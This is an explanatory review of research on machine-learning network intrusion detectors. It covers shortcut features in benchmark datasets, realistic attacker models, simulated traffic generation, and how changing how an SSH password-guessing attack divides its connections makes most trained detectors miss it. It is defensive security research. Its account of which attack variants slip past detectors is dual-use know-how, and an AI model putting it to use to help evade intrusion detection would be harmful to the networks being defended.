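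The improved model still flagged 27% of harmless traffic on the new network, which made it far from usable. In the other direction, removing the suspect features helped too little to matter. A model trained on CICIDS2018 without them found only 3.9% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. Atif and Ali suggest that this model had learned to look for high volume, which most attacks in CICIDS2018 have and many in UNSW-NB15 lack. If so, the model also needed more examples of low-volume attacks, which removing features does not provide.

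### The cost of removing features

Roy and Minu's experiments seem to show both a benefit and a drawback to giving the model these values. Their full set of 75 features included addresses, ports and 12 fields about applications and protocols, one of which was the HTTP header that identifies the browser. They trained and tested on separate recording sessions. Cutting the set to the 55 behavioural features raised one model's F1, averaged over attack and harmless traffic, from 88.4% to 92.6%. Removing only the addresses barely changed it, to 88.1%, so the ports and application fields appear to account for most of the lower score. But results varied by six to eight percentage points between runs, so the four-point gain is only modest evidence that removing these fields helps.

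The loss in detection was in DNS beaconing, in which an infected device keeps in touch with its controller through what look like ordinary requests for a website's address. Three of the four models found 27.8% of these records when given all 75 features, but none found any when given only the behavioural features.

Roy and Minu think the models had memorised the attacker's address, since a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack records outside ARP spoofing. If so, the detectors lost nothing that would have helped them catch another attacker. The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report recall for beaconing after removing only the addresses, so the ports or application fields may have contributed. Beaconing is hard to detect because one beacon looks much like one legitimate request. Roy and Minu recommend features that summarise many connections over time, though they did not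 test any.

One compromise is to keep a feature but make it less precise, as Verkerken and colleagues did with ports. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) tested a similar scheme on traffic from industrial devices, sorting ports into three ranges plus a category for records without a port. Four small models reached an F1 of about 0.97 on the network they were trained on. On two other networks, with attacks as rare as in the original recordings, F1 fell to between 0.09 and 0.28.

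The five most influential features in a decision tree were all port categories, which together had 83% of the total influence. The top feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack records in the training data but in only 0.42% and 0.09% of those on the other two networks. Hakim and colleagues conclude that coarser categories moved the shortcut without removing it. Their evidence is good, but it is unclear how much of the decline came from the ports, because they did not train a comparison model without port categories and one of the other datasets also lacked TCP flags.

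The same could happen if a designer sorted window sizes into small, medium and large. If only the laboratory's attacking machine had a small window, the category would identify it as well as the exact number did.

### Clients that read slowly

Slow denial-of-service attacks are the best reason to monitor window size. If a client reads a large file slowly, its memory for incoming data fills up and it announces a smaller and smaller window. The server has to pause sending while keeping the connection open and the unsent data ready, and many such clients together can occupy all its connections.

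Here the window is part of how the attack works, so a detector could in principle use it without knowing the attacker's operating system. The usual features are poorly suited to this. CICFlowMeter records the initial window, which a client announces before it has any data to read. Atif and Ali's data includes the maximum window, which stays large even if the window later shrinks. The smallest window, or the share of the connection during which the window stayed near zero, would be more informative.

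Even these measurements would produce some false alarms. A video player that has buffered enough to keep playing may stop reading data for a while, and so may an overloaded laptop. Counting the stalled connections from each source would help distinguish these cases from an attack.

A detector might also catch slow readers without any window feature, because stalled connections tend to last a long time, and duration was the best indicator of the slow attacks in CICIDS2017. None of the studies discussed here measures how much window features would improve detection of slow-reading clients, so the argument for them is based on how TCP works. A fair test would need recordings of both hostile and harmless slow readers from a variety of machines.

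### What a detector can learn from HTTP headers

The model can use header values only if the detector can obtain them, which depends on the type of input and on encryption. Flow records can include them. For example, the dataset that Roy and Minu used has a column for the browser header, because its makers included application fields as well as traffic statistics.

| Detector's input | Unencrypted HTTP | HTTPS, without the keys |
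|---|---|---|
| Basic flow records | Only the effect of headers on size | Only the effect of headers on size |
| Flow records with application fields | The headers chosen by the designer | No header values |
| Full packets | All headers | Encrypted content, with sizes and timing |
| Logs from the web server | The headers that the server logs | The same, since the server decrypts the request |

If the traffic is encrypted, switching from flow records to full packets doesn't let a detector read the request's header values. Verkerken and colleagues note that packet analysis may not be feasible in that case and that flow records could be more informative. A detector that needs header values has to run where the request is decrypted, such as on the web server or on an intermediary that holds the server's keys. An organisation can do this for its own websites, but not for traffic to servers whose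 keys it doesn't have.

Once a header value is available, the designer has to decide how much weight to give a field that the sender can usually fill with any text. Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a header value h:

- odds of attack after seeing h = odds before × P(h given attack) / P(h given harmless)

Suppose that one request in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and that half of the attack requests name a known attack program in the browser field. One harmless request in 100,000 also does so, perhaps because a security team is testing the site. Such a name is then 50,000 times as common in attack requests as in harmless ones, and a request that carries it has a 98% chance of being an attack. Suppose also that the other half of the attack requests name a common browser, as do half of the harmless ones. That name is equally common in both groups, so a request that carries it still has a 0.1%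 chance of being an attack.

An incriminating header value can be strong evidence of an attack, but an ordinary one should never clear a request. A classifier won't learn this difference unless its training data contain examples of it. If all recorded attacks carry one program's name and all harmless requests carry browser names, the model can learn to treat any request with a browser name as harmless. It would then classify the recorded traffic very well but miss every attack that sends a browser name.

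Header values can also identify a person. *Facade* (2024) describes a system for detecting insiders who misuse their access, and warns that browser strings and login cookies in requests to internal websites probably reveal who sent them. A model could then learn to recognise the sender and ignore the behaviour. The classifiers above learn by a different method, but they could also learn to recognise the source of the traffic if each user or attack program in their training data has a characteristic header.

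### Should designers drop whatever an attacker can change?

A feature can also be risky because attackers control it, even when it isn't a shortcut. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes a defence in which the designer uses a perturb-ability score to judge which features an attacker would find hard to manipulate, given the constraints of network traffic. The designer then gives the model only those features or masks the others.

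If the model has no window feature, an attacker gains nothing from a change that affects only the window. Removing features is a weaker defence against changes that also affect the remaining features, and it makes an attack undetectable if only the removed features distinguished it from harmless traffic.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many attackers would actually make the change. Take an invented detector that finds 98% of attacks with an unaltered window and 60% of those with an altered one. Without the window feature it finds 90% of both, with the same false positive rate. If p is the share of attacks with an altered window, the two versions perform equally when

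- 98 − 38p = 90, so p ≈ 0.21

Dropping the feature is better than keeping it if the share of attacks with an altered window, p, is more than about a fifth. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that deliberate evasion is much less practical than most research assumes, partly because outsiders cannot see a detector's output. If they are right, few attacks may have a deliberately altered window, which weakens the case for their defence. But p also includes attacks whose window differs only because the attacker uses a different operating system.

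How easily an attacker can change a feature also depends on the attack. Password guessing usually works just as well from a machine with a different initial window, but a slow-read attack needs the server to wait, so a consistently large window would defeat its purpose. Similarly, most attacks work equally well with any browser name, but one that exploits a fault in how a server processes a header has to put something unusual in that header. Giving each feature a single score for all attacks would miss these differences.

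It is better to leave out the initial window size if a model is trained only on CICIDS2017 or CICIDS2018. Each password-guessing session in those datasets has a single attacking machine, so a model cannot learn to distinguish the attack from the computer that ran it. If many types of machine had produced both attacks and harmless traffic in the recordings, a designer could restore the feature and test it on machines absent from the training data.

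## Which changes can a real attacker make, and how can they be tested?

Much of the research on evasion changes data that exist only on devices a real attacker rarely controls, such as the switch that copies the traffic or the detector itself. The resulting recall figures apply to an attacker with unusual access and may poorly predict recall when an ordinary attacker uses a different program or setting.

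### Feature values, packets and actions

Researchers change attacks at three points between the attacker's machine and the model, and each requires different access.

| What changes | Example | Access a real attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values (a feature-space perturbation) | Doubling a record's duration | The detector's own software, between the extractor and the model |
| Recorded packets | Adding bytes to packets in a saved capture | The device that captures the traffic, or a way to send the edited packets so that they arrive exactly as edited |
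| Actions on a host (a host-space perturbation) | Running a port scan more slowly | The host that carries out the attack |

Changing feature values is the easiest test to run, because a researcher needs only a published dataset and a model. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a real attacker could do this only by interfering with the conversion of traffic into features, which requires full control of the detector's machine-learning component. An attacker with that much control would have more direct ways to avoid an alert.

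Editing a saved capture is closer to reality because the extractor then computes all the features from the same packets, so the totals and averages stay consistent. But the capture shows the traffic as it passed the router, after it had left the attacker's machine. If the attacker sent longer packets, they would use more bandwidth, and the network might delay, drop or resend some of them. The router's capture would then differ from the edited file.

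Verkerken and colleagues accept that an attacker could edit a capture and replay it from a controlled host, and they would count this as a host-space perturbation if the attacker has the necessary privileges. In a test, however, the detector should receive the traffic the router captures during the replay, not the edited file.

### Earlier work on realistic attackers

In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues contrasted the feature space with the problem space, where attackers change real objects such as programs or packets. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that an attacker who has worked out which feature values would escape detection still has to find traffic that produces them. This is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. For example, many packet sequences would produce a record with 12 packets, a mean size of 300 bytes and a maximum of 900, but most of them would not carry out the attack.

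Researchers disagree about what the problem space covers. elShehaby and Matrawy use the term for changes to packets or capture files, but Verkerken and colleagues argue that most network attackers can work only on their hosts.

Apruzzese and colleagues divided the attacker's access into five "powers" and judged how realistic each one is.

| Power | What the attacker would have | How realistic |
|---|---|---|
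| Training data | The ability to read or alter the training examples | Unlikely, since they sit on protected machines or with a vendor |
| Feature set | Knowledge of what the detector measures | Partial knowledge is realistic, because detectors tend to measure similar things |
| Detection model | Knowledge of the trained model's internal settings | Unlikely |
| Oracle | Feedback on how the detector classifies the attacker's traffic | Difficult, and usually limited |
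| Manipulation depth | The ability to change traffic or feature values | Realistic for traffic, but not for feature values |

An attacker needs feedback to tell which changes work. Outsiders can rarely see a detector's alerts, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe exceptions, such as when the detector is connected to a system that automatically blocks traffic, or when it is a commercial product that the attacker can also buy. Repeated trials on a live network may still set off other alarms, and a purchased copy is informative only in a network that resembles the victim's.

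A survey of work up to March 2021 concluded that the most realistic attacker changes traffic, knows some of the detector's features, and has neither feedback from the detector nor access to its training data. Of the 39 attack scenarios it lists, 34 altered feature values and only five altered traffic. Only one of those five, from a 2019 study by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, also met the other conditions. Changing the traffic in that study reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%.

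Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, also assumed an attacker who can change only the traffic from devices they control. They varied how many of the detector's features this attacker knew. For password guessing against Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from neural networks, the evasion rate was 72% when the attacker knew all the features and 50% when they knew none.

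Editing traffic can break an attack, so Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in a test network of virtual machines. The altered attacks had the same final effect in every case, although denial-of-service traffic arrived at a lower rate. Verkerken and colleagues accurately describe this study as an edit to a recorded capture, but they don't mention the replay. Han and colleagues call their method offline and suggest that it could be used on a live network by replaying the altered traffic.

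### What makes a change a host-space perturbation

Verkerken and colleagues model an attacker who controls a set of hosts H and pursues a goal G through a set of operations O. They define a host-space perturbation as any different set of operations, O′, that achieves G from the same hosts.

Both O and O′ must generate traffic that the detector analyses. The definition sets no limit on how much the traffic may change, but the number of alternatives it allows depends on how broadly the researcher states the goal. For example, "scan the ports" allows far more alternatives than "scan the ports slowly with this program".

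To use the definition in a security test, a researcher also has to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Verkerken and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Goal:** the attacker wants the same result as before, and also wants to escape detection.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows no more than before, but expects the detector to catch the original method.
- **Capabilities:** the attacker gains no additional hosts or privileges.
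- **Strategy:** the method changes, but involves only operations on hosts the attacker controls. Bribing an employee for a password would not count.

The condition on capabilities excludes some changes that look small. Slowing down all of a machine's traffic may require administrator rights, so it is valid only if the attacker already has them. Verkerken and colleagues call replacing a compromised machine's operating system "almost-invalid" because in practice it would require physical access. That judgement does not apply to attackers who work from their own computers, since they have already chosen the operating system.

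The conditions on goal and knowledge, like NIST's definition of evasion, exclude someone who uses an unusual program without knowing about the detector. That person's traffic may be identical to a deliberate evader's, so a tester can use the same recordings for both.

### Had anyone tested such changes before?

Verkerken and colleagues searched the literature from six starting papers. Three of these had analysed 38, 46 and 88 works from leading venues between 2017 and 2023. The team took all of those works and added every paper that had cited the other three starting papers by the end of 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 316 papers. They kept the 201 that used terms such as "adversarial attack" at least three times, and two researchers examined these to see where each study had made its changes.

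None of the 201 papers clearly describes an attempt to evade a detector by running different commands on the attacker's host. Most use edited versions of existing data, and only 12 include new network traffic.

The partial exception is a 2024 study by Catillo and colleagues, who delayed an attack's traffic by changing the attacking machine's network configuration. This change needs administrator rights and also slows any harmless traffic between that machine and the target. Verkerken and colleagues found no detailed account of what the attacker could do, so they could not tell whether the study met their conditions.

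They acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work because their selection favours reputable and recent papers. Older studies seem the most likely to be missing. Following citations forward finds only papers newer than the starting ones, and the keyword filter would remove a study that described its attacks as variants or as a test of generalisation.

Some earlier experiments came close to the idea. In 2002, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion adapted common attacks to the blind spots of a detector that monitored a single machine, and in 2018 Homoliak and colleagues ran exploits under altered network conditions. The review is good evidence that recent research on adversarial attacks has neglected changes on the host, but weaker evidence that nobody had tried them.

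### Is evasion practical?

elShehaby and Matrawy maintain that evading a learned network detector remains impractical. They reviewed studies published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's aim down into the steps it requires. To escape by changing feature values, the attacker needs access to those values and up-to-date knowledge of the model, which regular retraining makes harder to keep. To escape by changing packets, the attacker has to keep both the connection and the attack working, and the packets must still produce the intended features after extraction.

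The features limit which changes an attacker can make. Some describe the server's replies, which the attacker does not write. Others depend on one another. For example, if the number of packets stays the same, a connection cannot last longer while all the gaps between its packets get shorter.

elShehaby and Matrawy do find three approaches that might work, each with a drawback. An attacker could try to infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, but these also vary with network load. Training a substitute model is another possibility, but the study they examined assumed access to half of the target's training data. Finally, an attacker could make simple changes blindly. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this the most practical approach because it requires no knowledge of the detector, but they warn that it works inconsistently and can even make an attack easier to detect.

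Verkerken and colleagues give random padding added to packets as an example of a blind change. An attacker who uses a different program is in a similar position. The researchers argue that such an attacker needs no access to the features and no additional privileges. The attacker also does not need to produce particular feature values, so most of the requirements in the attack tree do not apply.

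The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because both doubt that real attackers can easily make precise, calculated changes to features or packets. Verkerken and colleagues quote an earlier paper by elShehaby and Matrawy on how hard this is. The remaining question is how much a simple change matters if nobody can be sure it will work.

A method that works only sometimes is of little use to an attacker who must avoid every alert, but it still matters to a defender, who has to consider all the attacks that arrive. Suppose one attack in five happens to be a variant that the detector misses completely, and the detector catches 99% of the rest. Its overall recall is 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, even if none of the attackers intended to evade it.

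Records of real intrusions could show how often this happens, but Verkerken and colleagues support their claims about attackers' habits with reasoning and experiments, not with a documented intrusion. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a study in which Apruzzese and industry researchers could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, the calculations that show how to change an input to mislead a model.

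The closest real cases concern phishing detectors. The case study in NIST's taxonomy supports the view that attackers prefer crude methods. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss an attack in which researchers lowered the score that Google Chrome's phishing filter gave a page from 0.99 to 0.45. But the researchers could test as many pages as they liked on their own copy of the browser, and attackers can rarely test a network detector so freely.

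Even a thorough search of incident reports might not answer the question, because investigators who later discover a missed attack may not be able to tell why the attacker chose a particular program.

### Are these adversarial perturbations at all?

Some researchers would say that changing the whole attack is not an adversarial perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that an attacker could evade a detector with a completely new malware variant, but that this "would defeat the purpose of adversarial attacks", which is to make small, imperceptible changes. By that standard many host-space perturbations would not qualify, since changing one setting on a host can alter dozens of features by large amounts. (Giovanni Apruzzese is also an author of the paper that defines host-space perturbations.)

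Verkerken and colleagues reply that security researchers now use the term more broadly, including for changes that a person can easily see. They add that a small change on the attacker's machine may produce a large change in the features.

A more ordinary name for this failure is poor generalisation, which is accurate whatever the attacker intended. In 2021 Engelen and colleagues warned that a detector trained on one configuration of an attack program might not generalise to others. The choice of name matters mainly because researchers who count only small changes to features as adversarial may never test a different attack program.

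### What goes wrong when researchers edit recordings

Editing an existing record takes less work than rerunning an attack, so Verkerken and colleagues tested whether the two methods give the same result. They had recorded two variants of SSH password guessing on a home network, one with a single guess per connection and the other with up to six before the server closed the connection. If the number of packets grew in proportion to the number of guesses, a connection with six guesses would contain about six times as many packets as a connection with one.

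They imitated the variant with several guesses by multiplying the packet and byte counts in real single-guess records by six, and imitated the single-guess variant by dividing the counts in real multiple-guess records by six. They updated all the dependent features so that no record contained impossible values. They then tested each imitation on models trained on the real variant it was meant to resemble. These models had detected the real variant almost perfectly, so they should also have detected a good imitation.

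Two of the five models did, a neural network and a support vector machine. The other three, all built from decision trees, had a recall of 0. A researcher who tested only the edited records would have concluded that these three detectors miss an attack they actually detect very well.

The sixfold estimate ignores the fixed cost of a connection. However many guesses follow, the two machines first have to connect and agree on encryption keys, and at the end they close the connection. If this takes F packets and each guess takes g, then

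- packets with six guesses / packets with one guess = (F + 6g) / (F + g)

With invented values of F = 20 and g = 5, the ratio is 50/25, or 2. In the real recordings, the number of packets from the attacker differed by 60% between the variants, and the number from the server differed by 155%. Verkerken and colleagues had expected several features to change but could not have predicted which ones or by how much.

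Two models detected the imitations, but this is weak evidence that the imitations were good. Both kinds of model, when trained on single-guess records, also detected the real variant with several guesses, so they may have classified a wide range of records as attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues advised researchers to check that edited features remain consistent with one another and within possible limits, such as the maximum packet size. This check is useful but not sufficient. Verkerken and colleagues' imitations satisfied such constraints, but a possible record is not necessarily one that the attack would produce.

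Turning one variant into the other by editing packets would have required the researchers to delete or invent entire connections, including the server's replies and realistic delays. Verkerken and colleagues do not think a person could do this accurately.

In this experiment, editing made three detectors look worse than they were. Editing could also make a detector look better than it is, for example if the researcher left out a side effect that makes the real variant harder to recognise.

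### Generating fresh attack traffic

A more reliable method is to run the variant on a host, capture its traffic where the detector would, and compute the features from that capture. Verkerken and colleagues did this on the home network with its owners' permission. They also recorded hours of ordinary traffic to check for false alarms. To protect the owners' privacy, they released the flow records but not the packets.

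Many researchers have no network where they can run attacks. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that creates a small isolated network for this purpose. Its machines are containers, lightweight software environments that behave much like separate computers. The researcher writes a scenario file describing the attacker, one or more targets, the network conditions and the label for the resulting records. ConCap then runs the attack, captures the packets, extracts flow records and labels them.

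ConCap can label traffic automatically because the attacking container does nothing except attack and the network carries no background traffic, so nobody has to separate attacks from harmless connections afterwards. Other researchers can repeat an experiment from the scenario file alone, without downloading a large dataset such as CICIDS2018, which takes up more than 400 gigabytes. ConCap starts in under three seconds on a laptop.

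To check how realistic ConCap's traffic was, Verkerken and colleagues compared ten network activities in ConCap and on a real network, and found negligible differences in packets and flow records. When they ran four activities 100 times each, the output varied somewhat between runs, as it does on real networks, so a tester should run each variant more than once.

ConCap mainly generates attack traffic, and researchers can take the harmless traffic from a benchmark or from the network they want to protect. A model trained on this mixture may learn to recognise ConCap instead of the attack, another case of shortcut learning. Similarly, in tests, a model trained on a benchmark might miss a generated variant because ConCap's network differs from the benchmark's, not because the attack was changed.

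For their tests on CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018, Verkerken and colleagues therefore configured ConCap to resemble the original machines and network. When they plotted their own recordings of the original attack with the CICIDS2017 records, the two formed a single cluster. A more direct check is to regenerate both the original attack and the variant, then measure recall on each.

| Recall on the regenerated original | Recall on the regenerated variant | Likely explanation |
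|---|---|---|
| High | High | The detector recognises this variant |
| High | Low | The variant caused the misses |
| Low | Low | The test network may have caused the misses |

One of their results shows why this check is worthwhile. When they reran the original attack under altered network conditions or on a newer operating system, nine of ten models trained on the benchmarks still detected most of it, but the tenth, a random forest trained on CICIDS2018, detected none. If that model also misses a variant of the attack, the changes made to create the variant may not be the reason.

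Containers also limit tests of how the operating system affects the initial TCP window size. They normally share the host computer's kernel, the part of the operating system that handles TCP, so installing a different system inside a container may leave the window size unchanged. A researcher would need separate physical or virtual machines to measure the effect.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Adding new traffic to an existing dataset is of limited use if the dataset's records are wrong. Engelen and colleagues found errors at several stages of CICIDS2017's creation, and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of its records.

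The most common error came from a misunderstanding of TCP. A connection normally ends after both sides announce that they have finished sending, but CICFlowMeter closed the record after the first announcement. The few remaining packets became a separate record with the same label. These leftover records made up 25.9% of the dataset, so many records labelled as attacks contained no attack. After the correction, the number of SSH password-guessing records fell from 5,898 to 2,988.

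Models could also learn a shortcut from the leftovers. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest told the leftovers of different attacks apart using four largely irrelevant features, including the initial forward window size. This is another reason to distrust that feature's high ranking in the original data.

Labelling by schedule also wrongly counted failed connections as attacks. Engelen and colleagues gave a separate "attempted" label to attack connections in which the attacker had sent no content. In the botnet traffic, two out of three attempts by infected machines to reach their controller had been refused. Once the researchers corrected the records and treated attempted connections as harmless, recall for botnet traffic rose from 0.45 to 0.99, so the low original figure was mostly due to faulty data.

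In slow denial-of-service attacks, many connections failed because the attack had already disabled the server, so the new label removes evidence that the attack was succeeding. Engelen and colleagues had in mind detectors that judge each record alone, which cannot tell this kind of failure from any other. A detector that counts failures over several minutes could use this evidence.

Relabelling could not fix the records of one of the flooding attacks. The attack program was meant to keep connections open but signalled the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Engelen and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use these records as intended.

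In 2022, Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined errors in CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018. Verkerken and colleagues used the corrected versions of both datasets and extracted the records with the repaired CICFlowMeter. Anyone who adds traffic to a benchmark should likewise process the original and new traffic with the same version of the extractor. Otherwise the records may differ only because the two versions divide connections differently.

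The corrected datasets still contain only the attacks their makers recorded. Engelen and colleagues recommend that future datasets include several programs and configurations for each kind of attack. Not every setting needs its own recording, however. Verkerken and colleagues found one setting that changed neither the flow records nor recall when the password-guessing program attacked a single server.

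## What happens to detection when a brute-force attack is run differently?

Verkerken and colleagues tested this with the two variants of SSH password guessing from their imitation experiment. The first makes up to six guesses per connection, and the second uses a separate connection for each guess. CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 contain only the first variant, so a model trained on either benchmark has no examples of the second.

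The researchers trained five kinds of classifier. Three use decision trees: a single tree, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. The other two were a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and a neural network. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the harmless records and 80% of the attack records, leaving out the initial window sizes, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

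### Recall on the two benchmarks

The researchers generated new attack traffic with ConCap to test the benchmark models on separate connections. The table gives each model's recall. The "all attacks" column is for models trained on every attack in CICIDS2017, and the other columns are for models trained only on SSH password guessing.

| Model | 2017, shared | 2017, separate | 2017, separate (all attacks) | 2018, shared | 2018, separate |
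|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.997 | 0.224 | 0.214 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.998 | 0.490 | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.998 | 0.986 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.993 | 0.000 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Neural network | 0.998 | 0.000 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Recall fell from 100% to zero for all five models trained on CICIDS2018. On CICIDS2017, gradient boosting still caught nearly all the attack records, but the support vector machine, the neural network and three more complex models, including a language model, missed every one.

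The intermediate figures are averages over five trained models. If each of the five random forests had caught either all of the records or none, their average would be a multiple of 0.2. The average was 0.490, so at least one forest caught only some of the records.

Gradient boosting lost its advantage when it was trained on all attacks in the dataset. Verkerken and colleagues interpret this as a case where learning to recognise many attacks weakens detection of a particular one. The difference could also be due to chance, because no training record required the model to flag the region where the variant falls. The model may have learned a broad rule that happened to cover that region from one training set but not from the other. Training on different subsets of the attacks would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports only this one comparison.

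The near-perfect recall on shared connections is probably slightly inflated, because the SSH attack in each benchmark comes from one session, which makes the training and test records very similar. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reduces this similarity by training on the earliest 70% of each attack and testing on the latest 30%. Three models still detected between 96.2% and 99.8% of the attack records. The similarity therefore seems to inflate recall too little to explain a fall from 1.000 to 0.

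### Did the simulated network cause the misses?

In the paper that introduced ConCap, Verkerken and colleagues regenerated the original shared-connection attack as a control and tested the same five kinds of model on it.

Recall on the regenerated original attack was between 0.869 and 1.000 for models trained on CICIDS2017 and between 0.859 and 0.907 for those trained on CICIDS2018. The simulation therefore lowered some models' recall by up to about 14 percentage points, which is too little to explain the recalls of zero. Gradient boosting trained on CICIDS2017 had higher recall on the separate-connection variant (0.986) than on the regenerated original (0.869), although the figures come from separate experiments and may not be exactly comparable.

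### Recall on a home network

For the home-network test, Verkerken and colleagues ran both variants without a simulator, between two laptops on a network with more than 35 active devices, including game consoles and smart light bulbs. They trained one set of models on each variant, together with 12 hours of the household's ordinary traffic. Every model detected at least 99.9% of the variant it was trained on. The table shows each model's recall on the other variant.

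| Model | Trained on shared, tested on separate | Trained on separate, tested on shared |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| Neural network | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The three tree-based models failed in both directions, but the neural network failed in only one. This may be because shared connections have more packets and last longer than separate ones. A neural network trained on separate connections may also flag shared ones, which differ from harmless traffic in the same way but by more. One trained on shared connections may set its boundary too far from harmless traffic to catch separate ones. The benchmark results fit this explanation, since the support vector machine and the neural network missed all or nearly all of the separate connections there too, but the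 paper doesn't test it.

The trees may have failed in both directions because failing a single threshold test is enough to put a variant among the harmless examples.

### How complete was the failure?

The paper's abstract states that detectors that catch one form of the attack "cannot detect any attempt" made in the other. The two tables support a weaker claim. They cover 25 combinations of model and training data:

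- In 17, recall on the unfamiliar variant was 0 or below 0.001.
- In five, it was between 0.073 and 0.490.
- In three, it was at least 0.986.

The body of the paper concludes that the change bypasses most models, which is accurate.

The five middling results would also look better to an operator than they do in the table, because recall is the share of attack records detected, and an operator may need only one alert to start investigating. In one of the ConCap paper's tests, the separate-connection variant produced 3,400 flow records. A detector with a recall of 0.073, the lowest of the five, would raise about 248 alerts during an attack of that size. Verkerken and colleagues regard the decision tree and the random forest on CICIDS2017 as bypassed, but hundreds of alerts about the same two machines would be hard to overlook. A much shorter attack might still go unnoticed, and a detector with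 a recall of 0 would raise no alerts for the attack, however long it lasted.

All of these models wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 harmless records. A lower alert threshold might have caught more of the variant while raising more false alarms, but the tables give results at only one threshold for each model.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tests models on attack families absent from their training, which seems harder, but uses a more lenient threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless records. Its random forest detected 76.2% of the unseen families' records on average, and its other three models detected between 22.8% and 40.2%. So a detector can miss a larger share of a familiar attack run in an unfamiliar way than of a new kind of attack. The comparison is loose, however, because the models in that study also received the initial window sizes.

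### How one change spreads through a flow record

These detectors have no feature that counts the guesses in a connection, but changing that number affects many features they do monitor.

Part of the effect can be estimated from recordings that Verkerken and colleagues made on two physical machines when they validated ConCap.

| | Separate connections | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3,400 | 578 |
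| Packets | 95,194 | 33,103 |
| Packets per connection | 28.0 | 57.3 |
| Guesses per connection | 1 | About 5.9 |

The last row assumes that both runs made the same 3,400 guesses, which fits the limit of six per connection. A shared connection then has 4.9 more guesses than a separate one and 29.3 more packets:

- packets per guess ≈ 29.3 / 4.9 ≈ 6
- packets to open and close a connection ≈ 28 − 6 = 22

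Nearly four-fifths of the packets in a separate connection are therefore part of the fixed cost that the sixfold estimate ignored.

Timing changed more than packet counts did. Verkerken and colleagues compared the average feature values of the two variants on the home network.

| Feature | Shared connections compared with separate ones |
|---|---|
| Duration | 416% higher |
| Average gap between packets | 144% higher |
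| Packets from the server | 155% higher |
| Packets from the attacker | 60% higher |
| Packets per second | 60% lower |

The paper is inconsistent about which variant has longer flows. One passage states that separate connections last more than four times as long as shared ones, but the reason it gives, that shared connections carry more guesses, would make the shared ones longer. A later passage attributes the longer gaps between packets to shared connections.

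The table follows the second reading because a client that makes six guesses on one connection has to wait for six refusals, which should keep the connection open longer. The packet counts also support this reading. If shared connections last 5.16 times as long and have 0.40 times as many packets per second, they should contain about 2.1 times as many packets. On the physical machines, they contained about 2.0 times as many (57.3 / 28.0). The opposite reading would give separate connections twice as many packets as shared ones, which contradicts those recordings.

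Duration rose about fivefold while the number of packets only doubled. Most of the time in a connection therefore seems to go into waiting for the server to check and refuse guesses, whereas most of the packets in a single-guess connection go into setting it up. As a result, going from separate to shared connections raises the duration and packet counts but lowers the packet rate.

CICFlowMeter also records some quantities in several features. Duration, total connection time and the summed gaps in each direction measure nearly the same thing, and all four differed by 416% or 417%, so a tree that splits on any of them would be affected. When Verkerken and colleagues plotted the records in two dimensions, the separate connections formed their own cluster, away from the shared ones. Such plots can distort distances, but this one is consistent with the recall figures. Models retrained on examples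 of the variant detected it, so the features contained enough information to recognise it.

The attacker in these experiments did not calculate which changes would evade detection. By contrast, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, used optimised changes to cut brute-force detection on a laboratory testbed from 95% to 5%, but they altered feature values rather than the packets themselves.

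### Other programs, networks and operating systems

Verkerken and colleagues also took the models they had trained on SSH password guessing in the two benchmarks and tested them on attacks run with two other guessing programs, under altered network conditions, or from a newer version of the attacking machine's operating system.

| Change | Extra access the attacker needs | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A different program | None | At most 0.021 in 11 of 20 tests, 0.214 to 0.658 in four, and at least 0.879 in five |
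| Altered network conditions | Administrator rights | 0 for one of ten models, and 0.729 to 0.993 for the rest |
| A newer operating system | In practice, physical access | 0 for one of ten models, and 0.750 to 0.956 for the rest |

Changes that required more access were not more evasive. The researchers do not explain this result in detail, but the flow records suggest a reason. A flow-based detector responds to how the attack divides its work among connections and how long each one lasts. An attacker with administrator rights can delay or drop packets, but the program still makes the same guesses in the same order on the same connections. Changing the operating system also leaves the program's behaviour largely intact. A different program may organise its connections and pauses differently, and switching to one usually requires no extra access.

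Verkerken and colleagues ran the same attacks on physical machines and in ConCap's simulated network, and found the same number of connections and the same packet content. ConCap's traffic had fewer packets than the physical machines' traffic, by 18% for separate connections and 10% for shared ones, mainly because the machines acknowledged data differently. Moving from separate to shared connections had a larger effect, changing the packet count per connection by about 100%.

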